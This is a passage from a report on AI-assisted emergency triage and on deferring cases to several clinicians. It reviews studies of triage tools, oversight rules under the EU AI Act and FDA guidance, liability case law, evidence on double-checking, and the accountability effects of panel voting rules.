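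Removing a second opinion also leads to more missed cases when more patients are at risk. The second reader in the Dutch programme found 0.8 extra cancers per 1,000 women, whereas a second clinician whose mistakes were independent of the first's would catch about seven more urgent cases per 1,000 patients like the one in the example.

Screening also allows more time for decisions than emergency care. About 3.8% of examinations in MASAI went to a consensus meeting, and such a meeting would often take too long in an emergency department.

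Finally, screening programmes can check their decisions against biopsies, which show whether a recalled woman has cancer, and cancer registries, which record most cancers that appear later. The nearest emergency equivalent of an interval cancer is a patient rated non-urgent at triage who then needs critical care within hours or days. Hospitals would learn of these cases much sooner than screening programmes learn of interval cancers, but they could miss patients who went to another hospital or died at home. As in the Californian study, some of the patients they counted would have looked well at triage.

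## Does handing cases to clinicians make front-line triage safer?

Handing cases to clinicians might make front-line triage safer, but nobody has shown this yet. Front-line triage means sorting people who arrive at an emergency department, visit a clinic or ask for help online. It has had no trial equivalent to MASAI in breast screening. Most studies test how well software predicts patients' outcomes from their records. Some give clinicians the software's advice and measure what changes. Very few let the software hand over a case.

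Even studies of advice are scarce. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, included only six studies from 2020 to 2025. They had between 146 and 22,272 patients, and the software ranged from voice-based note-taking to predictions of urgency.

### Predictions from records

In an October 2026 review of 27 studies of AI and digital triage, Ashour and El-Banna pooled four studies on predicting critical care or deterioration among adults in emergency departments, and found an AUC of 0.874. Results varied a lot between hospitals, so the AUC in a new study could be anywhere from 0.803 to 0.922. Four studies compared AI directly with the usual method, and the AI's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher.

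An AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, but a triage service also has to choose a cut-off. Ashour and El-Banna therefore modelled 10,000 emergency visits and projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false escalations. These projections depend on assumptions about how common critical illness is and where the hospital sets its cut-off, and they were not observed in patients.

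If the projection were right, even the worst combination would avoid 600 units of harm and add only 240, using the losses from the earlier example (50 for under-triage and 2 for over-triage). But the projection assumes that a better rating leads to better care, which still needs testing. The review also found that many studies reported calibration poorly and had not tested their models at other hospitals, though a deferral rule needs both good calibration data and outside testing.

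Records can also mislead software the same way they mislead people. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a study in *npj Digital Medicine* by Jarrett and colleagues (2026), who used real emergency records from two American hospitals. They paired each patient who later got worse with one who had looked equally sick on arrival but did not get worse, and asked several language models which of the two to see first. They then added one detail to the summary of the patient who got worse.

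With neutral information, the models chose the right patient well above chance. Describing that patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department changed the choice to the wrong patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording was more harmful than neutral wording of the same fact, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift. There were 221,556 comparisons in all, and the results varied widely between models.

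Alexander notes that staff also tend to take such patients less seriously, so a clinician who reads "frequent visitor" in the same record may make the same mistake as the software, and a second clinician may repeat it. Handing over the case would help more if at least one of them assessed the patient before reading the label. This is speculative because the experiment involved no clinicians, and the models compared pairs of patients instead of ranking a waiting room.

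### Language models on written cases

A consumer chatbot usually has no clinician behind it, so it can hand over an emergency only by telling the user to seek emergency care. If it under-triages the emergency, the handover never happens. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, under-triaged 51.6% of true emergencies in a structured test. The assistant was also prone to social anchoring, meaning that other people's opinions about the symptoms swayed its advice.

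Jia and colleagues tested OpenEvidence, a product for physicians, and found that it leaned towards urgency instead. So the failure isn't common to all language models. Neither result gives an error rate for real users, whose emergencies may be more or less obvious than those in a test set.

Other tests have been much more favourable to AI. In April 2026, *Science* published a study in which a language model outperformed physicians on emergency cases. The Conversation's *AI in the Emergency Department* (2026) describes the model's advantage as greater diagnostic accuracy at triage. As with the pooled diagnoses described earlier, diagnosing accurately isn't the same as judging urgency, because a correct diagnosis of pneumonia doesn't establish how long the patient can wait.

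### Advice in emergency departments

The largest body of data from working triage desks comes from Taylor and colleagues, who studied an AI tool in three American emergency departments. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) reuses those data and describes the tool, which predicts the risk of critical care, emergency surgery and admission from the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and existing conditions. Within seconds, it shows the nurse a recommended triage level from 1 to 5, with reasons. The nurse can ignore the recommendation, so the tool is advising the nurse rather than deferring cases to clinicians.

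The researchers compared the 180 days before each department adopted the tool with the 180 days after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 (most urgent) | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

After adjusting for other changes, the researchers attributed 15.6 minutes of the shorter stay to the tool. The number of patients at levels 1 and 2 hardly changed (22,769 before and 22,721 after), so the main change was that nurses placed far more people in the two least urgent levels. That frees beds and shortens queues, but it also risks under-triage, so a shorter stay doesn't show whether the change was safe. A better measure is the number of patients at levels 4 and 5 who needed critical care soon afterwards.

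A before-and-after comparison is also weaker than a randomised one. The departments adopted the tool between May 2021 and April 2023, when the pandemic was still changing how many people came and how ill they were. Several employees of the corporate group that sells the tool co-wrote the economic study. These limitations don't make the efficiency gain implausible, but the gain is not evidence that triage became safer.

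A tool can also fail because people stop opening it. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) followed SHAKED, a system built on several language models, for four weeks in an emergency department. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. These figures are from *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026).

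The median or average stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations finished 9.4 minutes sooner with the tool, but that difference could be due to chance. The share of doctors using the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks, and the odds of a doctor opening it fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. If that rate held, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening the tool at the start of a shift would have about a 7% chance eight hours later.

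The developers had been more optimistic. According to the American Technion Society's *A New Era of Emergency Medicine*, they said the system had cut an hour from the time needed to admit patients and 25 minutes from the wait for specialist consultations. Both accounts could be true, because these measures differ from total length of stay, but the controlled comparison deserves more weight.

The absence of adverse events is only mildly reassuring. Even if all 1,138 patients had been exposed to the tool, zero events would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 380. If doctors weren't opening the software, it had little chance to harm or help patients.

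Automatic deferral would avoid part of this problem, because the system sends a case without anyone having to open anything. But a tired clinician still has to answer it. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 acute care clinicians. Of these, 75% said they would trust AI for stable patients, but only 44% would for emergency patients whose problem was still unclear. Those are the patients a triage system most needs help with. The survey used hypothetical situations, so it shows attitudes better than behaviour, and most respondents worked in intensive care.

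### The Nairobi trial

The best randomised evidence on advice comes from primary care in and around Nairobi. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 clinics. Most consultations there are with clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to ask. The trial randomised 103 of these officers to work with or without an AI check on their notes.

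As the officer typed, GPT-4o read the record and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a critical concern. The officer could then change the diagnosis or treatment, or carry on. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. A panel of family physicians judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

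Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the raw difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group's patients and 8.6% of the other group's. The reversal is legitimate, but a small benefit that appears only after adjustment should be read with caution.

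In absolute terms, the plausible range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, so its results rule out a benefit that large fairly well, but not a modest one. The AI group had 14 deaths or hospital admissions and the other group had 17, far too few to compare. The trial did not include people who needed immediate emergency treatment.

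Officers with the AI were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in their notes. Better notes may eventually lead to better care, but notes can also improve because the software supplies good wording.

The red alerts are the most useful part of the trial for designing a deferral system. The panel reviewed 1,000 of them and rated the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' response clinically unjustified in 716 cases.

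So the software's alerts were usually reasonable, and they went to the clinician whose decision they questioned. The trial didn't test sending red alerts to a second clinician instead, who might also have dismissed them. But the 716 unjustified responses are a good reason to try it, and they weaken the case that giving a human the final say is a sufficient safeguard.

### A physician who reviews the AI's interview

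*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a design, tested by researchers at Google, that is closer to handing over the decision. The system, guardrailed AMIE, interviews the patient by text but may not give individual medical advice. It then writes a summary with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a primary care physician later reviews the summary and decides.

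In 60 simulated consultations with actors, the AI gathered information and proposed plans better than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians working under the same restriction. After a physician's review, the final decisions were also better when the AI had done the interview. Oversight took physicians less time than full consultations had in earlier work.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians, as Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge, because clinicians don't normally interview patients without giving any advice. The physicians could see the AI's proposal when they decided, so the comparison also gives little evidence about whether they would catch a rare, serious error. Every case went to one physician, so the system didn't have to judge which cases needed a physician, or how many.

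### Disputed cases in oral cancer screening

One field study sent disputed cases to several specialists. *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 602 people screened between June and December 2025 in eastern Taiwan, which has a lot of oral cancer and few specialists.

1. Trained staff who were not specialists photographed each person's mouth with a handheld device, taking about eight pictures.
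2. Software checked the quality of each picture and asked for another if necessary, up to three times.
3. A second program marked lesions green (no action), yellow (follow-up) or red (refer to a specialist).
4. Three oral and maxillofacial specialists separately reviewed all the usable pictures. They could see the software's colours.
5. If the three disagreed about a lesion, they met and settled on an answer.

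They disagreed about 112 lesions. The software had marked 68 lesions red, and the specialists finally judged 12 of those to be high-risk. They also found four high-risk lesions that the software had not marked red. It had marked one yellow and one green, and had not detected the other two. It therefore caught 12 of the 16 high-risk lesions, or 75%, with a confidence interval from 50.5% to 89.8%.

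The study gives the counts for red lesions before and after the meetings.

| | Lesions on which all three agreed at once | All lesions, after the meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Red and high-risk | 10 | 12 |
| Red but not high-risk | 12 | 56 |
| High-risk but not red | 4 | 4 |

Including the disputed lesions added 44 false alarms and only two confirmed high-risk lesions, and the number of misses stayed at four. The meetings seem to have helped mainly in deciding which red flags to dismiss, whereas the misses were found because three people had looked at every picture.

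If the service had sent specialists only the lesions that the software marked red, all four misses would have gone uncorrected. If it had sent yellow lesions as well, the specialists would have had a chance to correct one of the four. The two lesions that the software never detected had no colour or doubtful score, so a rule based on the software's own findings could not have referred them.

The study doesn't measure any saving in specialists' time, either. Three specialists reviewing 4,283 pictures amounts to almost 13,000 readings, for 16 high-risk lesions.

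Because the specialists saw the software's colours, they may have agreed with it too often. If a green mark made all three less attentive, they could have overlooked a lesion the software had missed, and the study would have recorded the software's result as correct. Liu, Huang and colleagues acknowledge this. They had no biopsies for most lesions and did not follow people up, so they had no later evidence to reveal lesions that both the software and the specialists missed. The true sensitivity could therefore be lower than 75%.

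The researchers also left out 533 pictures, 11% of the total, because they were missing or too poor to use. That is reasonable when measuring how well software reads a picture. But in a working service, an unreadable picture is one of the clearest reasons to ask a clinician to look at the patient, and those handovers would add to the workload.

### Software that calls a team

In at least one study, software summoned several clinicians to a patient. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues in which a hospital alert automatically activated the rapid response team, the group that comes to the bedside when an inpatient is getting worse. Inpatient mortality was lower with the automatic alerts, and the team was called out more often.

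This is the most encouraging result for handing cases to a group, because the outcome was death and the software acted without anyone having to read its advice first. It is still an association, so other changes at the hospital could explain some of it. The patients were also already in hospital beds, and each prediction used repeated measurements, whereas a triage desk has one set of vital signs and a few sentences about the patient. A rapid response team also examines and treats the patient, so any benefit may come from faster treatment rather than from several people judging better than one.

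### When the AI is better than the clinician

Deferral changes the result only for the cases that the system hands over, so it makes triage worse if the software is more accurate than the clinician even on those cases. In all six datasets that Berger and colleagues used, software alone performed better than software with people added. In Brown and colleagues' emergency records, software was better than the clinicians at triage.

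The most direct evidence comes from a study by Nover and colleagues (2025) at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York. *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that over two months, more than 500 nurses in seven hospitals predicted at triage whether each patient would be admitted. The medical reference service epocrates gives the results for 46,912 visits. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and correctly predicted 64.8% of admissions, while a model trained on earlier visits was right 85.4% of the time and correctly predicted 70.8% of admissions. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone.

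The last finding counts against deferral more than the gap in accuracy does. A deferral system combines a model's answers with a nurse's by using the model's for some patients and the nurse's for the rest, so the best possible combination must do at least as well as the best deferral rule. If the researchers' combination was close to the best possible, no deferral rule could have gained accuracy by handing some of these patients to the nurse.

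Whether nurses' lower overall accuracy matters depends on how they compare with a model on the difficult cases it hands over. Suppose the model is right about 92% of the easiest four-fifths of patients and 59% of the rest, which gives roughly the Mount Sinai figure of 85.4%. If nurses are right about 70% of the difficult fifth, handing over those patients raises overall accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. If they are right about 55%, it lowers accuracy by 0.8 points. We can't tell from published averages whether handing over difficult cases would raise or lower accuracy.

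Accuracy is the wrong measure because a missed emergency does more harm than a false alarm. But software can weigh those harms too, so this difference doesn't show that a clinician would do better. Software would rate the example patient urgent, at an expected loss of 1.84. A clinician's expected loss has to be lower than that, including the loss from the consultation itself.

A second reply is that the Mount Sinai study tested predictions of admission. Clinicians decide whom to admit partly by whether beds are free and whether anyone is at home to look after the patient. A model that predicts admission well has learned how the hospital makes that decision, which is useful for planning beds. A nurse could be worse at predicting admission and still be better at spotting who is in danger. The study therefore doesn't show that nurses have nothing to add about urgency, but it does put the burden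 of proof on anyone who assumes they have something to add.

The strongest reply is that a clinician at the bedside can find out things that aren't in the record. They can notice that a patient is grey and sweating, press on the abdomen, repeat a doubtful blood pressure or ask the daughter whether her father is usually this confused. Tests on written cases don't measure this advantage, because the software and the physicians get the same text. They also credit the software with observations that a person made. The tool in Taylor and colleagues' departments needs vital signs and a main complaint, and the AI in Nairobi could read only what the officer had written.

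The value of such information is easy to calculate. Suppose the software has already extracted everything useful from the example patient's record and correctly puts the chance of urgency at 8%. A clinician who only rereads the record adds nothing and costs 0.5, so asking brings the loss to 2.34. Now suppose the clinician goes to look for a physical sign that 80% of urgent patients like this one have, and 10% of non-urgent ones. Treating the patient as urgent only if the sign is present has an expected loss of:

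0.5 + (0.08 × 0.20 × 50) + (0.92 × 0.10 × 2) = 0.5 + 0.80 + 0.18 = 1.48

That is lower than 1.84, so asking is worthwhile even though the software is better at reading records. "Patients like this one" means patients whose records look identical, so the sign has to separate the urgent from the non-urgent among them. A sign that only accompanies a fast heart rate adds nothing if the record already includes the heart rate. This could be why the nurses at Mount Sinai didn't improve the model, although they had met the patients.

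The calculation supports asking the clinician only for an observation, which is narrower than the handover assumed in most deferral research. The software could still combine that observation with the record and make the decision. If the software is better at weighing evidence, asking a clinician to check whether the patient is sweating is better than asking them to decide how urgent the case is.

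It also changes who should be on a panel. Two physicians who separately read the same screen add little to a strong model. A nurse who examines the patient and a pharmacist who discovers that the patient stopped taking their tablets last week may judge urgency less accurately than either physician, but each can give the software information it didn't have.

Better software will still leave fewer cases to hand over. In the earlier example, asking a clinician was worthwhile only within a limited range of probabilities, and a better model places fewer patients in that range. GPT-4o, which the Nairobi trial used, is already far behind current models. A service that never updates its referral rule will probably end up asking clinicians about cases that the software judges more accurately than they do.

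## Who is accountable when several clinicians were consulted?

Suppose a man with diabetes comes to an emergency department feeling sick and tired. Triage software estimates an 8% chance that his case is urgent, and the router consults a nurse, a general practitioner and an emergency physician. The emergency physician answers "urgent" and the other two answer "not urgent". The hospital follows the majority, so the charge nurse, who sees only the result, sends him to the waiting room. Two hours later he collapses from a heart attack.

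There seems to be no reported court ruling on a case that AI triage referred to several clinicians. The best guides are general law, studies of double-checking on hospital wards, and experiments with mock jurors. They suggest that the hospital would be easiest to hold accountable. Responsibility is least clear for the router's settings and the majority rule, which none of the clinicians chose.

### From the developer to the waiting room

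| Who | Duty | Record that would show whether they met it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test the system for this use and disclose its known weaknesses | Results for patients with diabetes, instructions to the hospital |
| Hospital | Choose a suitable product, staff the panel, check results locally | Local tests, rotas, audits of missed patients |
| Whoever set the router | Take clinical advice on thresholds, panel size and voting rule | A dated log of each change, with a name and a reason |
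| Each consulted clinician | Judge the case with reasonable care | The answer, its time, and what was on the screen |
| Charge nurse | Act on the result with reasonable care and reassess the patient if he gets worse | Waiting-room observations, any attempt to overrule the panel |

Hospitals are probably least used to treating the router's settings as clinical decisions. In an earlier example, cutting the loss for under-triage from 50 units to 10 made the router send the same kind of patient to the waiting room without consulting anyone. A manager who made that change to shorten queues would affect thousands of patients, and without a log nobody could later prove who made it.

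In *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), the Minnesota Supreme Court let a negligence claim go ahead against a hospital doctor who had allegedly advised a nurse practitioner, by phone, against admitting a woman he had never met. American courts have often treated informal advice between doctors as a favour to a colleague, but here it was enough that he could foresee that the nurse practitioner would rely on his advice. A panel member whose vote decides where a patient waits is in much the same position, even if they see a quick answer on a screen as a favour.

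Asking a colleague can also shift responsibility. In the English case *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a junior doctor put a catheter into a baby's vein instead of an artery and asked a registrar to check the X-ray. The registrar missed the mistake. The Court of Appeal held in 1986 that the junior had met the duty of care by asking, but that the registrar had not. (The House of Lords later ordered a retrial on whether the error had caused the baby's blindness.)

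Under a majority rule, it gets harder to prove that any one clinician caused the harm when more of them make the same mistake. In the example, the man would have had immediate care if either the nurse or the general practitioner had answered "urgent". If all three had answered "not urgent", changing one answer would still have left a majority against him, so each clinician could argue that their own mistake made no difference. Courts have ways around this argument. It fails under the rule "urgent if anyone says urgent", because any one of them could have changed the result. The 2025 review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out that opaque software also makes it harder to prove who caused the harm.

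In an NHS hospital, the patient would normally claim against the trust, which is liable for its employees' negligence, so he wouldn't have to work out whose vote mattered most. Many American doctors are not hospital employees and carry their own insurance, which gives each doctor's lawyers more reason to blame the other doctors.

### The EU's rules on human oversight

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rules on oversight, but they do not apply to triage systems yet. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists software as high-risk if it prioritises emergency department patients without clinical assessment or diagnosis. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical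 devices.

*EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes draft guidelines under which a triage system may also be a medical device. If it needs an outside assessor's approval, it gets the later compliance date, so a product that assesses patients clinically could have eight months longer to comply than one that only sorts the queue. A proposal from December 2025 would move the AI requirements for medical devices into device law.

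Cooley also lists 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The original Act gave that date as a final deadline for systems already on the market, so a public hospital buying a new product shouldn't assume the date applies.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 14 does not require a clinician to look at every case, or more than one clinician to look at any case.

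The EU AI Act requires two people to check the results of remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance, for example on camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Such legal requirements for more than one person are rare, and this one does not cover medicine. It also exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers the two-person check disproportionate. The Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from one organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The article that sets the requirement doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer.

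A router that uses a patient's risk to set the number of clinicians is probably high-risk, although a developer might argue that it only chooses who looks at a case. In the European Commission's examples for public benefits, software that only names the right office to assess an application is not high-risk, but software that assesses a healthcare application to decide whether it needs a closer examination is, even if a person makes the final choice to forward it. A router that sets the number of clinicians by risk is also deciding who gets a closer examination.

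*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests that range from simple checklists to experiments on how well people oversee a system. A checklist could confirm that the charge nurse had an override button, but it would take an experiment to find out whether nurses press it when the panel is wrong.

### American and British rules

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software counts as one. Critics had complained that the 2022 version imposed unnecessary limits, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports. The new version still treats urgent decisions strictly. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the version issued on 29 January,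 gives four criteria that software must meet to escape device regulation:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
3. It supports a clinician's judgement without replacing it.
4. It lets the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation.

The FDA considers software for time-critical decisions to fail the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for that review. For example, software that recommends a care pathway can go unregulated if it is for chronic back pain, but not if it is for back pain after an injury. Emergency triage software will therefore usually count as a device.

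The guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't settle who is liable when a patient is harmed. But the FDA's reasoning makes it harder for a hospital to rely on a rushed panel, because if clinicians have no time to review a recommendation properly, three quick answers are weak evidence that they scrutinized it.

The AI Act does not bind the United Kingdom. In Great Britain, triage software with a medical purpose comes under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which have no equivalent of the Act's Article 14. NHS clinical safety standards add further duties. Negligence law has no special test for AI. A court asks whether a responsible body of similar professionals would have acted the same way, and whether their reasons are logical.

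The closest British case on triage is *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), which did not involve software. A receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He left and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held the trust responsible, even though the receptionist was not a clinician. A court could well apply the same reasoning to wrong information from a triage program.

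Claims against developers are less predictable. In 2020, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers the law in the UK and Ireland, described courts as reluctant to hold developers liable. It is still unsettled whether software alone counts as a product under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987. The EU's new Product Liability Directive names software as a product and covers products sold after 9 December 2026. A patient who sues under it must show that the product was defective, but not that the developer was careless.

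### Does each extra reviewer add scrutiny?

Each extra reviewer may catch a mistake that the others missed. But reviewers may also rely on one another, so that each does less than they would alone. *Moral disengagement in psychiatric inpatient care for individuals who engage in self-injury* describes this as diffusion of responsibility, and gives "It was a team decision" as a typical phrase.

For decades, hospitals have also relied on more than one clinician by asking two nurses to check certain drugs. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Policy required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses.

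| Kind of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Second nurse had information from the first that could sway the check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

When policy required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11% lower if nurses did one, but the difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher). Each check took 6.4 minutes. The study is therefore evidence against the way nurses usually double-check, but it included only 36 independent checks, far too few to judge independent checking.

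The odds of an error were 29% lower when nurses chose to do a double-check that policy did not require. People may check more carefully when they think a check is worth doing, or more careful nurses may check more often. Either way, a signature is weak evidence that a check was done carefully. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, also warns that a documented check may not have been an independent one.

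*Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older study that did find fewer errors with two nurses (2.12 per 1,000 doses) than with one (2.98). If each check took 6.4 minutes there too, preventing one error would have taken about 120 hours of checking.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) measured effort directly in two laboratory experiments. In each, participants searched images for rare targets, about 20 working alone and 40 in pairs, one after the other. Neither partner put in less effort than people working alone when the second couldn't see the first's marks, but second partners who could see the marks spent less time searching than the first. The pairs still found more targets than individuals in both experiments.

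A second person usually adds something, but adds less after seeing the first answer. For the man in the waiting room, three logged answers would show that three people responded. They would count as three independent opinions only if the log also showed that each person answered before seeing the others' answers.

### Do clinicians take the blame for the software?

Clinicians may also take the blame for systems they do not control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. In a European survey of radiologists described in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected radiologists to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

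Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. Jurors could judge the radiologist more harshly for missing something the AI had found than for missing it when no AI was used. They were less harsh when told the AI's error rates, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*.

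The way radiologists used the AI also affected how people judged them. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after, even though the mistake and the harm were identical. This gives some support for asking clinicians to answer before they see the AI's output, but the same radiologist did both readings, so it does not show that consulting a colleague protects anyone.

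The same pressure exists outside American juries. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts in such cases. All three groups rated the doctor as less reasonable for rejecting AI advice that matched standard care.

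In the American ratings, doctors scored 0.42 points higher on a seven-point scale when they agreed with the AI, whichever dose they chose. A doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if it had not. For a non-standard dose, the scores were 5.16 and 4.74.

That effect is modest, and participants read short summaries alone instead of hearing evidence and deliberating as a jury. None of the experiments involved a panel of clinicians. But the results give clinicians a reason to go along with the software even when they doubt it. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that patients face extra tests and anxiety as a result. On a panel, this would push clinicians towards the same answer, which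 defeats the purpose of asking several.

### Who answers for a disagreement

The rule for settling a disagreement also determines who is responsible for the result.

| Rule | What happens to the man | Who answers for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Named lead clinician | Depends on the lead | The lead, while the others answer for their own advice |
| Majority | Waiting room | No one person, so in practice the hospital that chose the rule |
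| Most cautious answer | Immediate care | The hospital, including for delays to other patients |
| Arbiter | Depends on the arbiter | The arbiter |

Majority voting is the worst of these for accountability because nobody had to look at the emergency physician's warning and decide to ignore it. The nurse and the general practitioner can each point out that they gave only one of three opinions, and the charge nurse merely followed the result.

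One option is to appoint an arbiter who must decide when the clinicians disagree, as in breast screening. But arbitration takes time, and the arbiter never sees a case that all three clinicians misjudged in the same way. A named lead can decide faster, but may feel safest siding with the majority or the software.

Following the most cautious answer protects the man, but it changes the clinicians' incentives. A needless "urgent" rarely leads to a lawsuit, because the people it harms are others in the queue who will never know why they waited. Clinicians who fear blame could start answering "urgent" whenever they have any doubt, and the panel would then take up several clinicians' time only to treat everyone as urgent.

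A sensible compromise is to follow the most cautious answer unless a named lead overrules it and writes down why. The lead could then dismiss false alarms, but would be responsible for every warning they dismissed.

### What the patient can find out, and what happens to dissent

After a serious safety incident, English hospitals must by law tell the patient truthfully what they know about it. Telling this man only that "the triage team" had rated him as non-urgent would be accurate, but it would leave out how the rating was reached. A proper explanation would include the software's estimate, the three answers and the rule that overruled the emergency physician.

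Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in decisions that significantly affect them. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage, so a system that counted as high-risk only because it was a medical device would fall outside it. It doesn't entitle patients to the clinicians' names. In the EU and the UK, patients can ask for a copy of their records, but that helps only if the hospital kept each clinician's answer.

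Keeping those answers creates a risk for the clinicians whose votes prevailed. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* explains that once someone points out an abnormality on an X-ray, jurors find it hard to excuse the radiologist who missed it. A colleague's recorded answer of "urgent" would probably have a similar effect.

Clinicians routinely disagree. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* reports that in three studies, readers of trauma scans disagreed in 26% to 37% of cases. In one of those studies, the second reading changed the patient's care in only 2.3% of cases.

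A lone "urgent" is usually a false alarm too. If the three clinicians have the accuracy given earlier and make mistakes independently, about 1.6% of patients with this man's pattern of answers would be urgent. If the hospital sets the loss from under-triage at 50 units, sending him to the waiting room has an expected loss of 0.80, against 1.97 for treating him as urgent, so overruling the emergency physician was reasonable. At 150 units, the expected loss from the waiting room rises to 2.39, and overruling the physician was a mistake. A fair judgement of the panel therefore depends on the loss figure, which someone outside the panel entered into the router.

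Some clinicians will keep their doubts to themselves if the record could be used against them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) makes a theoretical proposal to keep records that help clinicians learn separate from those used to judge them. A hospital could not hide a warning about a patient in a private learning file. However, the hospital could limit the medical record to each clinician's answer, the time, the information they saw and the reason for any overruling, and leave the longer discussion of who should have noticed what to a separate review. In Jordan, 22 health professionals interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) wanted clear accountability before they would trust AI. The paper recommends written policies on how staff document, challenge and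 override AI output.

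## What must a safety case for multi-clinician deferral show?

A safety case for a router that consults several clinicians has to cover people as well as software. Even if the router always chose the right cases, patients would come to harm if all the clinicians missed the same sign or if nobody acted on their answers. There seems to be no published safety case for such a system, but standards for health software and machine learning give a good idea of what one would contain.

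### The parts of a safety case

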